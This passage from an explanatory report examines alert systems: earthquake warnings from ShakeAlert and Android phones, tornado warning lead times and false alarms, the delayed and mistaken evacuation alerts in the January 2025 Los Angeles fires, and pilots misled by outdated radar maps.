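| 2% of g | 100 km | 6.7 | 4 s | 29 s | about 25 s |
| 10% of g | 65 km | 8.0 | 18 s | 19 s | less than 1 s |

Someone 65 kilometres from an earthquake who wants alerts only for shaking of at least 10% of g gets almost no warning, because typically only a magnitude 8 earthquake would shake that place so hard, and recognising one takes 18 seconds. Real systems add further delays. If detection and delivery take 2 seconds and the person needs 3 seconds to act, a warning of less than 5 seconds before subtracting these delays is useless.

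Minson and colleagues also modelled the kind of earthquake that people often use to promote early warning, a magnitude 8 rupture that starts off the coast of northern California and runs south along the San Andreas fault towards San Francisco.

| Threshold chosen in San Francisco | Alert possible after | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of g | 20 s | 48 s |
| 5% of g | 38 s | 33 s |
| 10% of g | 54 s | 19 s |
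| 20% of g | 67 s | 8 s |

After 20 seconds the earthquake has reached only magnitude 7, and the system predicts light shaking in the city. Most ruptures that start this way stop before reaching magnitude 8, so a resident who wants the 48 seconds of warning has to accept many alerts for earthquakes that do no harm there.

Local variation makes precise alerts harder still, because actual shaking is regularly double or half what the magnitude and distance would suggest. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay Sundstrom and colleagues (2019) find that correct alerts are not the most common outcome even when the system has the right location and magnitude. In their analysis, the best overall strategy is to alert when expected shaking is far below the level that causes damage, which produces many false alarms but few missed alerts.

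### What each kind of error costs

An invented example shows when that strategy makes sense. A warning system receives 1,000 candidate signals, 20 of which are followed by strong shaking. For each one, it can alert at once or wait five seconds for more data.

| | Alert at once | Wait five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Strong shaking, people warned in time | 19 | 16 |
| Strong shaking, people warned late or never | 1 | 4 |
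| False alarms | 98 | about 10 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 16% | 62% |

The faster rule issues false alarms for only one in ten harmless signals, but there are 980 harmless signals, so false alarms outnumber correct alerts by five to one. Waiting prevents 88 false alarms but results in 3 fewer timely warnings. Alerting at once is therefore better if a timely warning prevents more than about 29 times as much harm as a false alarm causes.

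Taking cover easily passes that test. If a person spends one minute under a table for each false alarm, a timely warning has to be worth about half an hour of that person's time. Even a small reduction in the chance of a serious injury is worth more than that.

Stopping a train can do more harm, since hard braking can injure standing passengers and the line may have to close for an inspection. If a false stop closes the line for an hour, a timely warning must on average prevent harm equal to 29 hours of closure to justify stopping the train. If only one strong earthquake in a hundred would have derailed the train, the derailment must be as bad as 2,900 hours of closure. That might be true of a crowded high-speed train but not of a slow freight train. A train also needs longer than a person to respond, so waiting five seconds could make more than three otherwise timely warnings too late for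 it.

Operators can avoid part of this dilemma by slowing the train at the first alert and stopping it only after confirmation. Minson and colleagues point out that a train can speed up again if the alert proves needless. In a USGS announcement of the 2018 results, Meier listed other precautions that are easy enough to take before anyone knows how strong the earthquake will be, such as putting down saws and chemicals and backing away from warehouse racks.

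### How ShakeAlert has performed

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, the early warning system for California, Oregon and Washington. Its alert thresholds are low. According to the State of California's *Earthquake Warning California*, the state's MyShake app alerts people to earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more if the predicted shaking at their location is at least weak. Emergency messages, which reach phones without needing an app, go out for earthquakes of magnitude 5.0 or more if the predicted shaking is at least light.

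On 24 June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County triggered alerts to more than 4 million people. Some were as far away as San Jose and Modesto, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people*, and many felt nothing. For them the alert was a false alarm, although damage and injuries were reported nearer the epicentre.

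Low thresholds have not prevented missed alerts. The Congressional Research Service counted 41 public alerts for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or greater between October 2019 and September 2023. It also counted 12 earthquakes of that size that caused some shaking in the region but were missed by ShakeAlert. ShakeAlert underestimated the magnitude 7.1 Ridgecrest earthquake of July 2019 by 0.8 magnitude units. According to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System Performance during the 2019 Ridgecrest Earthquake Sequence*, it therefore predicted too little shaking for Los Angeles County, where public alerts were warranted. ShakeAlert's engineers traced the error to software and hardware faults, so waiting longer would not necessarily have corrected it.

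Delivering an alert takes additional seconds. In *Quantitative evaluations of earthquake early warning performance*, Saunders and Wald (2025) compared when ShakeAlert published its alerts with what people later reported. Many people had less warning than the publication times implied, or received the alert late or not at all. Saunders and Wald infer that delivery delays are substantial and vary widely.

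For the largest earthquakes, alerting a whole region at once may work better than a precise forecast. Thompson, Hartog and Wirth (2024), in *A population-based performance evaluation of the ShakeAlert earthquake early warning system*, simulated magnitude 9 earthquakes off the Pacific Northwest. They found that alerting the whole region as soon as ShakeAlert detected a magnitude 8 earthquake on the coast could eliminate missed and late alerts everywhere except close to the epicentre. Such detections are rare there, so this rule would seldom cause a false alarm, although one could occur if ShakeAlert overestimated the size of a magnitude 7 earthquake.

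On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, when no earthquake had occurred. This false alert had a different cause from the needless alerts in the worked example. Phones hundreds of miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area received the alert, and members of Congress described confusion among emergency managers in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025).

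USGS (2026) traced the error to five seismometers near the California–Nevada border. Three gave false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres, the fourth was faulty, and the fifth picked up noise in a built-up area. ShakeAlert's safeguards against such signals were insufficient.

Three of the five stations shared a fault, so the agreement among the five was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Waiting a few more seconds might have exposed the mistake, since a real earthquake of that size would soon have shaken many other stations. USGS plans to change how the software recognises false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast.

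### Google's network of phones

Many countries at risk have no seismic network dense enough for early warning. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses phones instead. When a stationary phone's motion sensor detects what may be a P-wave, the phone sends a signal and its rough location to a server, which looks for the same pattern from many other phones. The server can then send a "BeAware" notice for light shaking or a "TakeAction" alarm for stronger shaking. The alarm fills the screen and sounds even on a silenced phone.

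Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2025) report in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones*, published in *Science*, that the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years and delivered alerts in 98 countries. In a companion article, *Android Earthquake Alerts*, Stogaitis (2025), a Google engineer, reports that the typical error in the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. This improvement eases the trade-off between speed and accuracy, because an immediate alert is less likely to be wrong.

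Two earthquakes struck south-east Turkey on 6 February 2023, killing more than 55,000 people. Google's warning system estimated the magnitude of the first at between 4.5 and 4.9, when it was 7.8. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that Google sent 469 TakeAction alarms, although 10 million people within 98 miles of the epicentre could have received one, with up to 35 seconds of warning. Another half a million people received a quieter notice. The first earthquake struck at 4:17 in the morning, when only the TakeAction alarm would have woken people.

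Google's researchers later changed the algorithm and reran it on the first earthquake, where it generated 10 million TakeAction alarms. This is weak evidence of how the system would perform in the next great earthquake, because the researchers already knew which earthquake the new algorithm had to detect correctly. Google had told the BBC in 2023 that the system had performed well, and more than two years passed before its researchers published what had gone wrong. In the meantime, other countries had little basis for judging how far to rely on it.

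The system did better in April 2025, when a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck off the Turkish coast near Marmara Ereğlisi. It detected the earthquake in 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million people, as Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*. The median warning for weak shaking was 56 seconds, while people who felt moderate to strong shaking had between a few seconds and 20 seconds of warning, as expected from Minson and colleagues' calculations. But a magnitude 6.2 earthquake releases far less energy than a magnitude 7.8 one, so this success does not show that Google has solved the problem of 2023.

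### Tornado lead time and casualties

The US National Weather Service warns of a tornado when forecasters see one or judge that one is about to form. They can issue the warning as soon as a storm looks threatening or wait for clearer signs, but waiting can make the warning late. Brotzge and Erickson (2008) found in *NWS tornado warnings with zero or negative lead times* that slightly more than 10% of warnings from 2000 to 2004 came as the tornado formed or afterward.

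In *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (2008), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used records of more than 18,000 US tornadoes from 1986 to 2002 to estimate how casualties varied with warning lead time, after allowing for other characteristics of each tornado. Warnings reduced injuries by more than 40% at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead time rose to about 15 minutes, but were higher with longer lead times than with no warning.

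The second result depends on five deadly tornadoes, so Simmons and Sutter did not regard it as robust. Simmons offered several explanations in Live Science's *Early Tornado Warnings Not Always Helpful*. The largest storms stay on the ground longest and are easiest to detect early, so the most dangerous tornadoes tend to have long lead times regardless of how people respond. The most violent tornadoes can also destroy an ordinary house, so an extra half hour indoors makes little difference. People with time to spare may also try to escape by car, where a tornado is more likely to kill them than at home.

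The data did not include how people died, so they could not separate these explanations. Simmons noted that 8 of 23 people killed in Oklahoma and Missouri in May 2008 had been in cars, but he did not know whether they were fleeing or happened to be driving. One tornado that month killed 21 people although the average warning lead time exceeded the Weather Service's goals, according to the National Weather Service's *Mother's Day Weekend Tornado in Oklahoma and Missouri, May 10, 2008* (2009).

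Later data suggest that storm strength is an important part of the answer. Chatwin, Brooks and Klockow McClain extended the records to 2023 in *Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Death*. From October 2007 on, 2.2% of the tornadoes with advance warning killed someone, compared with 0.8% of those without. Forecasters more often see strong tornadoes coming, and 93% of the deadly tornadoes they warned of were strong, so the difference doesn't mean that warnings made tornadoes deadlier.

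Chatwin and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between lead time and whether a tornado killed anyone. But they did not compare equally strong tornadoes with different lead times, and only 298 of the 12,889 tornadoes with warnings were deadly. Differences in storm strength could have hidden a real benefit from longer lead times. The evidence for warning people up to about 15 minutes ahead is therefore much better than the evidence for longer lead times, but this is no reason to delay a warning that forecasters are ready to send.

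### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared areas by false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

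They also found that false alarms and lead times had effects of about the same size on casualties. If forecasters warn more readily, they catch more tornadoes but issue more false alarms, and the effects on casualties roughly cancel out. On these estimates, the Weather Service could not save lives just by changing its warning threshold. It would need better detection, which would improve both measures at once.

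Forecasters changed the warning threshold after the deadly tornado outbreaks of 2011, when critics called for fewer false alarms. In Chatwin and colleagues' data, the share of tornadoes without advance warning rose from 34% in 2007–2011 to 47% in 2012–2023, and the typical lead time fell from about 17 minutes to 11. Simmons still saw merit in fewer false alarms, as he told The Christian Science Monitor in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Comparing deaths before and after the change would not establish whether it was an improvement, because the earlier period includes the exceptional storms of 2011.

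Casualty records cannot show whether people ignored warnings. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele et al., 2015) surveyed people about what they had done within a month of a warning in their area. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. The paper estimates that a ratio 10 percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action.

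Most people in those counties did not think they had many false alarms. Almost 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("very frequent"), although the actual false alarm ratio in most areas was above 50%. Their impressions also did not predict how they responded to warnings. Habits that spread through a community might explain this, since people can learn to ignore sirens without counting false alarms. Or the counties may differ in some way that the survey did not measure. Trainor and colleagues urge considerable caution in interpreting the results.

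In four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that the actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken it. Respondents also reported much more relief and gratitude, and no more anger, after a false alarm than during a warning.

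The contradiction is weaker than it appears, because the surveys covered few counties with low false-alarm ratios and could easily have missed a moderate effect. The average ratio in the respondents' counties was about 88%, and about 30% of respondents lived where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. The surveys do show that people can experience a very high rate of false alarms and still say they respond to warnings.

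Reducing false alarms might not preserve trust if it meant missing more tornadoes. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and others in which false alarms and missed tornadoes both lowered trust in the Weather Service, and with it people's intention to respond to future warnings.

People may lose patience with earthquake alerts more slowly, because each person receives few of them. In Google's survey of alert recipients, 79% of those who felt no shaking still called the alert very helpful. The figure probably overstates public tolerance, since people who found the alert annoying had less reason to answer.

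### Time spent on confirmation

People who distrust a warning may check it instead of ignoring it, by looking at the sky, turning on the television or ringing a neighbour. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, 55% of people said that after a false alarm they would be more likely to seek further information before deciding whether to act on the next warning, and 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. A person can do both, but will then take shelter later than someone who obeys at once.

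That delay leaves less time to act. Suppose a family needs 3 minutes to reach a neighbour's basement. With 17 minutes of warning, it can spend up to 14 checking, and with 11 minutes it can spend 8. With 4 minutes, it has one minute to spare, which a look outside and a phone call could use up. Families who drive to a public shelter need much longer, as do people who must evacuate ahead of a wildfire. Forecasters who delay a warning to make it more reliable are in effect doing some of the checking for the public, which helps only if people then check less themselves.

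Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take shelter, look for more information, or protect their property. This suggests that more checking is not the main response to frequent false alarms.

Carnation, Washington, is below a dam whose warning sirens have repeatedly sounded false alarms. As a result, at least one resident would hesitate if they went off again. She told Nautilus that she would feel a rush of panic, then wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real. A siren gives her no way to check, but a message that included evidence for the alarm, such as the current water level and the time of the reading, could shorten the wait.

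## Evacuation alerts in the January 2025 Los Angeles fires

Wildfires usually give officials more time to warn people than earthquakes or tornadoes do, but people also need longer to respond because they have to leave the area. In Los Angeles County, fire commanders choose the areas to evacuate, and their decision passes through several offices and computer systems before an alert reaches anyone's phone.

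This arrangement failed twice in one week in January 2025. Residents of western Altadena received an evacuation order hours after fire was first reported there. The next day, an alert meant for a small area went out across Los Angeles County, which has 10 million people, and old alerts kept arriving after officials had cancelled the mistaken one.

### Fire west of Lake Avenue

The Eaton fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on 7 January in a canyon above Altadena. High winds grounded all aircraft half an hour later, so commanders could no longer see where the fire was spreading in the mountains. The fire destroyed more than 9,400 buildings and killed 19 people. All but one of them died west of Lake Avenue, a north–south street, according to LAist.

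Most of the times below come from Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), which Los Angeles County commissioned at its fire department's request. The 10:50 p.m. entry comes from a county summary of an earlier review by the consulting firm McChrystal Group.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:48 p.m. | First advisory, covering Altadena only east of Lake Avenue |
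| 7:26 p.m. | First evacuation orders, also east of Lake Avenue |
| 10:50 p.m. | First emergency calls about fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 11:49 p.m. | A fire department battalion chief reports a building on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 12:55 a.m. | A sheriff's deputy reports a house on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| 2:18 a.m. | Command staff hear on the radio that the fire is moving west and start choosing zones to evacuate |
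| 2:33 a.m. | Police report an entire block on fire west of Lake Avenue |
| About 3:00 a.m. | Command passes its list of zones to the county's emergency operations centre |
| 3:25 a.m. | Evacuation orders go to 12 Altadena zones west of Lake Avenue |
| 5:13 a.m. | The main fire front is one block west of Lake Avenue |

Parts of south-west Altadena did not receive an alert until almost 6 a.m., as Toohey and Jarvie reported in the Los Angeles Times.

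Citygate concludes that commanders did not delay the order, because it went out almost two hours before the main front crossed Lake Avenue. But wind-blown embers and fallen power lines start fires well ahead of a front. The people on the block that police found burning at 2:33 got their order 52 minutes later, so the arrival of the main front is a poor test of whether the order came in time.

Investigators also disagree about how early the westward spread was known. The Fire Safety Research Institute's *Southern California Fires Timeline Report Released* (2025) announced a separate study commissioned by the governor's office. According to the Los Angeles Times, that study found that the fire was spreading west as early as 9:30 p.m. and that several radio calls from 10:22 p.m. reported it heading towards Lake Avenue. Citygate says the commanders learned of the threat at 2:18 a.m.

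Some of the early reports may have been wrong. None of the locations in the emergency calls that began at 10:50 p.m. appears in the state's records of damaged buildings. The first building fire west of Lake Avenue that those records confirm is the house reported at 12:55 a.m.

Another dispute concerns a phone call shortly before 11:30 p.m. between the incident commander and the operations chief, who directed crews in the field. McChrystal Group reported that fire department staff in the field remembered suggesting evacuation orders for the foothills as far west as La Cañada, but command staff did not remember the suggestion. Citygate later found text messages, sent just after the call, that named only two zones in Sierra Madre, on the eastern side of the fire.

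McChrystal Group's amended *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) keeps the field staff's recollection but adds that the texts do not confirm it. The texts make it less likely that someone misheard a request for western Altadena, but they cannot show what the two people said during a six-minute call.

The texts do show a smaller timing problem. At 11:30 p.m. the operations chief asked for evacuation orders in two zones that had already received them at 11:08, and the commander replied that the request was in the queue.

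### Where the delay arose

Counting from the first confirmed house fire, the order took two and a half hours.

| Stage | Start and end | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the threat | 12:55–2:18 | 83 |
| Choosing the zones | 2:18–3:00 | 42 |
| Handing over, writing and sending | 3:00–3:25 | 25 |
| Total | 12:55–3:25 | 150 |

Measured from the battalion chief's report at 11:49 p.m., the first stage took 149 minutes and the total was 216 minutes. Delivery to phones added more time, but the county's records do not show how much.

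The first stage was the longest, even though people in the field had already detected fires. Their reports did not amount to a warning for commanders. From about 10:15 p.m., the dispatch centre forwarded emergency calls to the operations chief because it had no crews left to send. Between 1 and 2 a.m., crews were dealing with about 30 building fires, with a new request coming in every two minutes. Commanders also spent much of the two hours after midnight dealing with a warning that a fire at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory could be catastrophic.

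Much of what the commanders heard drew their attention east. A large fire in 1993 had first spread east and had not burned deep into the communities, and the Eaton fire also spread east at first. At 12:54 a.m., field personnel asked the operations chief to keep sending crews east. One minute later, the deputy reported the burning house west of Lake Avenue. This sequence fits Neerincx and colleagues' finding that people under time pressure hold more firmly to their first choice, although the records cannot show how much this tendency influenced the commanders.

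Satellite maps from FireGuard, a National Guard programme that tracks a fire's heat every 15 to 45 minutes, could have helped, but the commanders did not have them that night. The 1:07 a.m. map showed the most intense fire on a ridge, heading towards a canyon above Altadena. By 1:34 it was moving down into the canyon, 44 minutes before the commanders heard of the westward spread. Software that predicts fire spread would have helped less, because it works only for fires in vegetation and needs regular observations to correct its forecasts.

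A simpler program could have compared each reported address with the map of evacuated zones. By 12:55 a.m., Citygate's timeline lists five incidents west of Lake Avenue: two addresses where people needed help evacuating, two building fires and some burning bushes. A program set to notify the commander after the second incident outside the evacuated area would have done so at 11:49 p.m.

Such a rule would produce false alarms on a windy night, because fallen power lines start isolated fires, and Citygate thinks they caused many of the ones before midnight. But a needless message to a commander does far less harm than a needless evacuation. The commander could send someone to look or issue an evacuation warning, which is not mandatory.

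The 42 minutes spent choosing zones are harder to explain. Planners had drawn and named the zones before the fire, and a county representative who could pass on requests was at the command post. Citygate reports that a chief officer immediately recognised the need for more evacuations, but its timeline does not show how the time that followed was spent.

McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found that county policies were unclear and contradictory about who could decide on warnings and orders. Such policies could slow any decision, but the review did not establish how much delay they caused that night. Thomas Cova, who studies evacuations, told the Los Angeles Times in an article carried by FireRescue1 that the review had not answered the main question of what delayed the alerts.

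The last 25 minutes were close to normal. The usual chain from the field through the emergency centre to the alerting software took 20 to 30 minutes, according to WBHM's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources*. The county's representative relayed the list of zones to the emergency centre, where staff prepared and sent the messages. This would have been the easiest stage for software to shorten, for example by letting the commander select zones on a tablet and filling in a standard message for staff to check.

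The next table calculates when the order would have gone out if each stage had been faster, with everything else unchanged.

| Change | Order sent | Minutes earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over, writing and sending take no time | 3:00 a.m. | 25 |
| Choosing the zones takes 5 minutes | 2:48 a.m. | 37 |
| Both | 2:23 a.m. | 62 |
| Command recognises the threat at 12:55 a.m. | 2:02 a.m. | 83 |
| Command recognises the threat at 11:49 p.m. | 12:56 a.m. | 149 |

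Even if sending the evacuation order had taken no time, it would have gone out 27 minutes after police found the burning block. Shortening both of the later stages would have given people there 10 minutes' warning. Recognising the threat at 11:49 p.m. would have given them more than an hour and a half, even if the procedures that followed had been just as slow.

Not everyone would have received an earlier order or left in response. The county's summary of the McChrystal review describes older residents who were not monitoring alerts and may have had trouble moving. Staff started evacuating one retirement community two blocks west of Lake Avenue at 4 a.m., 73 minutes before the main front reached the area, and needed several hours to finish.

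Some residents also felt safe because people were repeating on social media that the fire was moving east. That was accurate early in the evening but not after the fire turned towards them.

### Summaries and coordinators

More information might not have helped the operations chief, who was already getting a new request every two minutes. *Improving situation awareness in crisis response teams* (Van de Walle, Brugghemans and Comes, 2016) tested two ways of organising reports for people in that position: adding regular summaries and sending every report through a single coordinator.

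They ran 16 sessions with experienced Belgian emergency professionals. Each team had a police officer, a fire officer, a medical officer and a general coordinator. For 50 minutes the team managed a simulated emergency, either a derailed train leaking hazardous materials or a firebombed bar. The researchers divided the sessions equally among four conditions:

- reports went directly to the officer responsible, without summaries
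- reports went directly to the officer responsible, and the team also received summaries
- all reports went to the coordinator, who passed them on, without summaries
- all reports went to the coordinator, and the team also received summaries

The summaries came every five minutes and contained only information the team already had. Using a coordinator delays when an officer sees a report, and a summary repeats information that may be several minutes old.

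Every ten minutes the researchers paused the exercise and asked people to rate their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what might happen next. The score combined three ratings from 1 to 7:

situation awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − attention available)

It can range from −5 to 13. The averages were:

| How information arrived | Whole team | Coordinator alone |
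|---|---|---|
| Directly, without summaries | 3.43 | 2.30 |
| Directly, with summaries | 4.30 | 4.65 |
| Through the coordinator, without summaries | 4.73 | 3.70 |
| Through the coordinator, with summaries | 3.48 | 0.70 |

Without summaries, teams scored higher when reports went through the coordinator than when they went directly to the officers. Adding summaries eliminated this advantage. Coordinators who read and distributed every report while also following the summaries rated the demand on their attention at 6.75 out of 7. When reports went directly to the officers, teams with summaries scored higher than teams without them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

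Experienced crisis managers who watched the exercises missed the problem. They thought teams understood the situation better with both a coordinator and summaries than in either condition without summaries, but the teams' own ratings showed no such advantage. A supervisor looking in on a command post could therefore think a new summary tool is working well while the person at the centre is overwhelmed.

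The experiment measured how well people thought they understood the emergency, not how quickly or how well they decided. Each condition had only four teams, and the analysis treated five ratings from the same person as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The coordinators' very low score in the combined condition is still a reason for caution, because an AI system that summarises incoming reports would give a busy commander one more thing to read.

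Citygate recommends that a specialist with no command duties advise the commander on whether the strategy is still working. If Van de Walle and colleagues are right about overload, the specialist should interrupt mainly when a report changes the commander's understanding of the situation. For example, the first building fire outside the evacuated zones would justify an interruption more than a routine update on 30 known fires.

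### Changes since the Eaton fire

The Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) accepts Citygate's recommendations, including the one for a specialist. The department now uses FireGuard and is testing a satellite service from OroraTech meant to track fires and flying embers when aircraft cannot fly. It has also added new technology to its commanders' tablet software and is buying a new dispatch system.

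These changes mostly address the first and longest stage of the delay. Satellite data would have given commanders a view of the mountains, but someone still has to notice when a new map shows a threat to a neighbourhood. FireGuard's maps can be up to 45 minutes old before the next one arrives, not counting processing time. A deputy's radio report of a burning house is much more recent, so the new dispatch system could matter as much as the satellites if it plots such reports against the evacuation zones.

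The department's list does not include an AI system that drafts or authorises evacuation alerts. A drafting tool would affect the last 25 minutes, and a person would still have to check the area and the wording.

The other stages depend more on staffing and clear authority. McChrystal Group recommended that the county formalise the whole evacuation process and expand its Office of Emergency Management, which had 37 full-time employees. PBS SoCal reported that the county's early changes included six new emergency-management positions. According to Los Angeles County, McChrystal Group also found that poor mobile coverage and unconnected software kept responders from sharing information consistently. A faster decision at the command post does little to speed up an alert if poor coverage then delays the list of zones.

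Survivors have objected to Citygate's conclusions, according to HeySoCal's *Investigation finds no fault in Eaton Fire evacuation decisions* (2026). Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* lists further reviews by the governor's office and the State Auditor, and an investigation by the state Attorney General.

### An alert for the wrong ten million people

On 9 January, a new fire, named Kenneth, threatened neighbourhoods on the county's western edge. At 3:56 p.m. the emergency centre sent an evacuation warning to phones there.

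A local agency sends an evacuation alert to phones through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), a federal network. IPAWS passes the alert to mobile carriers, which broadcast it from cell towers in the affected area. According to KEYT, phones receive it based on where they are at that moment, not where their owners live. A polygon on a map defines the area. CBS News reports that the county's software supplier, Genasys, uses an algorithm to draw these polygons.

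According to a congressional inquiry reported by Insurance Journal (2025), county staff had selected the right area. But the polygon marking that area never reached the part of IPAWS that handles wireless alerts. The alert therefore applied to the whole county, and the software did not warn staff that the polygon was missing.

Staff cancelled the Kenneth fire alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction 20 minutes later, according to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025). The original alert was vague about location, so people far from the fire could not easily tell it was not meant for them. Many had spent two days watching other fires spread through the county.

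Accounts of the cause differ. The congressional inquiry blamed a software failure and reported that Genasys believed a network disruption had stopped the upload. After the inquiry's report came out, Genasys publicly described a targeting breakdown amid overlapping systems and urgent decisions. Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that Genasys had traced the fault to version 2 of its user interface but could not reproduce it. Staff had seen nothing unusual on the screen before the alert went out.

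These explanations could all be true, since a flaw in the interface might lose a polygon only when the network fails at a particular moment. Genasys could not reproduce the error, so nobody can be sure that the company has fixed the cause. The congressional report suggested that McChrystal Group investigate the supplier's explanation further. McChrystal Group's review left out the alert because the county had limited the review to the Eaton and Palisades fires, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*.

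Genasys has since added a warning that appears before an alert goes to the whole county. The warning protects against a missing polygon, whatever the cause, provided the sender reads it under pressure. A safer design would block any alert without a polygon unless the user had deliberately chosen the whole county.

### Old alerts sent again

Despite the cancellation, alerts kept arriving through the night and into the following days. 6abc's *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion* quotes a county email reporting repeated countywide alerts while the system held no active ones. On 10 January, PVP Ready (2025), a public-safety site for cities on the Palos Verdes Peninsula, told residents that the system was still distributing the Kenneth message and that they faced no new evacuation warning.

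The county called these messages "echoes". Some had originally come from other agencies, so the fault extended beyond the county's software. In its April 2025 letter, the county relayed an early explanation from federal officials that cell towers had lost power during the fires and that their control software sent stored messages when power returned. Canceling an alert in the county's system would not necessarily remove copies that had already reached a tower.

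The congressional inquiry rejected the idea that downed towers were responsible. After receiving answers from the county, Genasys and the two federal agencies that oversee wireless alerts, it blamed three other problems:

- overloaded networks, which can delay a message until after it has stopped being useful
- messages without unique identifiers, which phones need in order to recognise a repeat
- long alert durations, which let towers keep broadcasting a message after the situation has changed

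The later account draws on more sources and deserves more weight, but both describe copies of a message still arriving after the decision to withdraw it. Each copy sounded the same alarm as a new warning. The message had no time stamp, so a resident who received it the next morning could not tell from the text that it was old.

The false and repeated alerts may have made people less willing to act on later warnings. According to KNX News, officials acknowledged that the alerts had lost credibility, but they gave no measurement of how people's behaviour changed. The studies of tornado false alarms have conflicting results, so they are a poor basis for estimating the size of the effect, especially since the Los Angeles alerts reached people during a real disaster.

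The county used the state's alerting system until 30 January while Genasys tested its safeguards. The county has added the date and time to its message templates, which lets recipients see how old a message is, although a tower could still send an expired one. The Federal Communications Commission has required carriers to add maps by December 2026 that show the emergency and the phone's location. Such a map could have shown someone in Long Beach at once that the Kenneth fire was on the other side of the county.

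## Old information that looks current

The repeated alerts in Los Angeles had no time stamp, but a time stamp can also mislead if it shows when a computer processed the data instead of when a sensor collected it. When a system stops, its last reading may stay on the screen as if it were new.

Pilots of light aircraft have died while using weather maps that were older than their labels indicated. In Ohio on 14 August 2003, control-room staff worked for almost an hour and a half without knowing that their alarm software had stopped. The blackout that followed left 50 million people without power in eight US states and Canada, according to *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* (Shepard, 2003).

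### How a radar map gets its age

Few light aircraft carry their own weather radar, but their pilots can receive maps from NEXRAD, the US network of ground radars. A map reaches the cockpit in four steps:

1. Each radar scans the sky at a series of angles. A full scan takes several minutes, so even one radar's picture mixes older and newer measurements.
2. The radar site processes the scan and sends it to a weather service provider.
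3. At set intervals, the provider merges the scans from many radars into one map, called a mosaic.
4. A ground station or satellite transmits the mosaic to the aircraft.

The age on the cockpit display counts only from the third step, so:

true age = age shown + age of the data when the provider assembled the map

Suppose a radar beam passes over a storm at 2:00. The radar finishes its scan at 2:04, and the data reach the provider at 2:06, just after it has assembled its 2:05 map. The data therefore go into the 2:10 map, which reaches the cockpit at 2:11. The display then shows an age of 1 minute, but the storm's position is 11 minutes old. Just before the next map arrives at 2:16, the display shows 6 minutes and the true age is 16. Monzon Baeza warned engineers about this kind of late time stamp.

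The radars that feed a mosaic scan at different times, so no single age is right for the whole map. Bass, Maciejewski and Reeves, in *Weather Product Latency Versus Data Age Differences and Impacts on Aviation*, mapped the age of each part of a mosaic from December 2017. The data were 3 to 4 minutes old in central Louisiana but more than 13 minutes old where Arkansas, Louisiana and Texas meet. Over part of Alabama, the age fell from more than 6 minutes to less than 2 when one radar sent an update.

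In a safety alert, the NTSB (2012) warned that the oldest data in a mosaic can be 15 to 20 minutes older than the age shown. It said such extreme cases are not typical, but even small differences matter when storms move or grow quickly. The table shows how far a storm travels as the data get older, with 25 knots as the lower speed.

| True age of the data | Storm moving at 29 mph | Storm moving at 60 mph |
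|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.5 miles | 1 mile |
| 5 minutes | 2.4 miles | 5 miles |
| 10 minutes | 4.8 miles | 10 miles |
| 21 minutes | 10 miles | 21 miles |

A pilot who sees a label of 1 minute would reasonably assume that the first row applies, but in the worst case the NTSB describes, the last row applies.

### Three fatal flights

One of the two accidents cited in the safety alert happened on 25 March 2010, when a medical helicopter was flying back to its base in Brownsville, Tennessee, ahead of a storm. About halfway through the flight, its display received a single radar image, labeled as about 1 minute old, which showed severe weather about 7 miles from the base. The data were actually about 5 minutes old, and the storm was already crossing the base when the image arrived. The helicopter crashed 2.5 miles short of the base, killing the pilot and two flight nurses.

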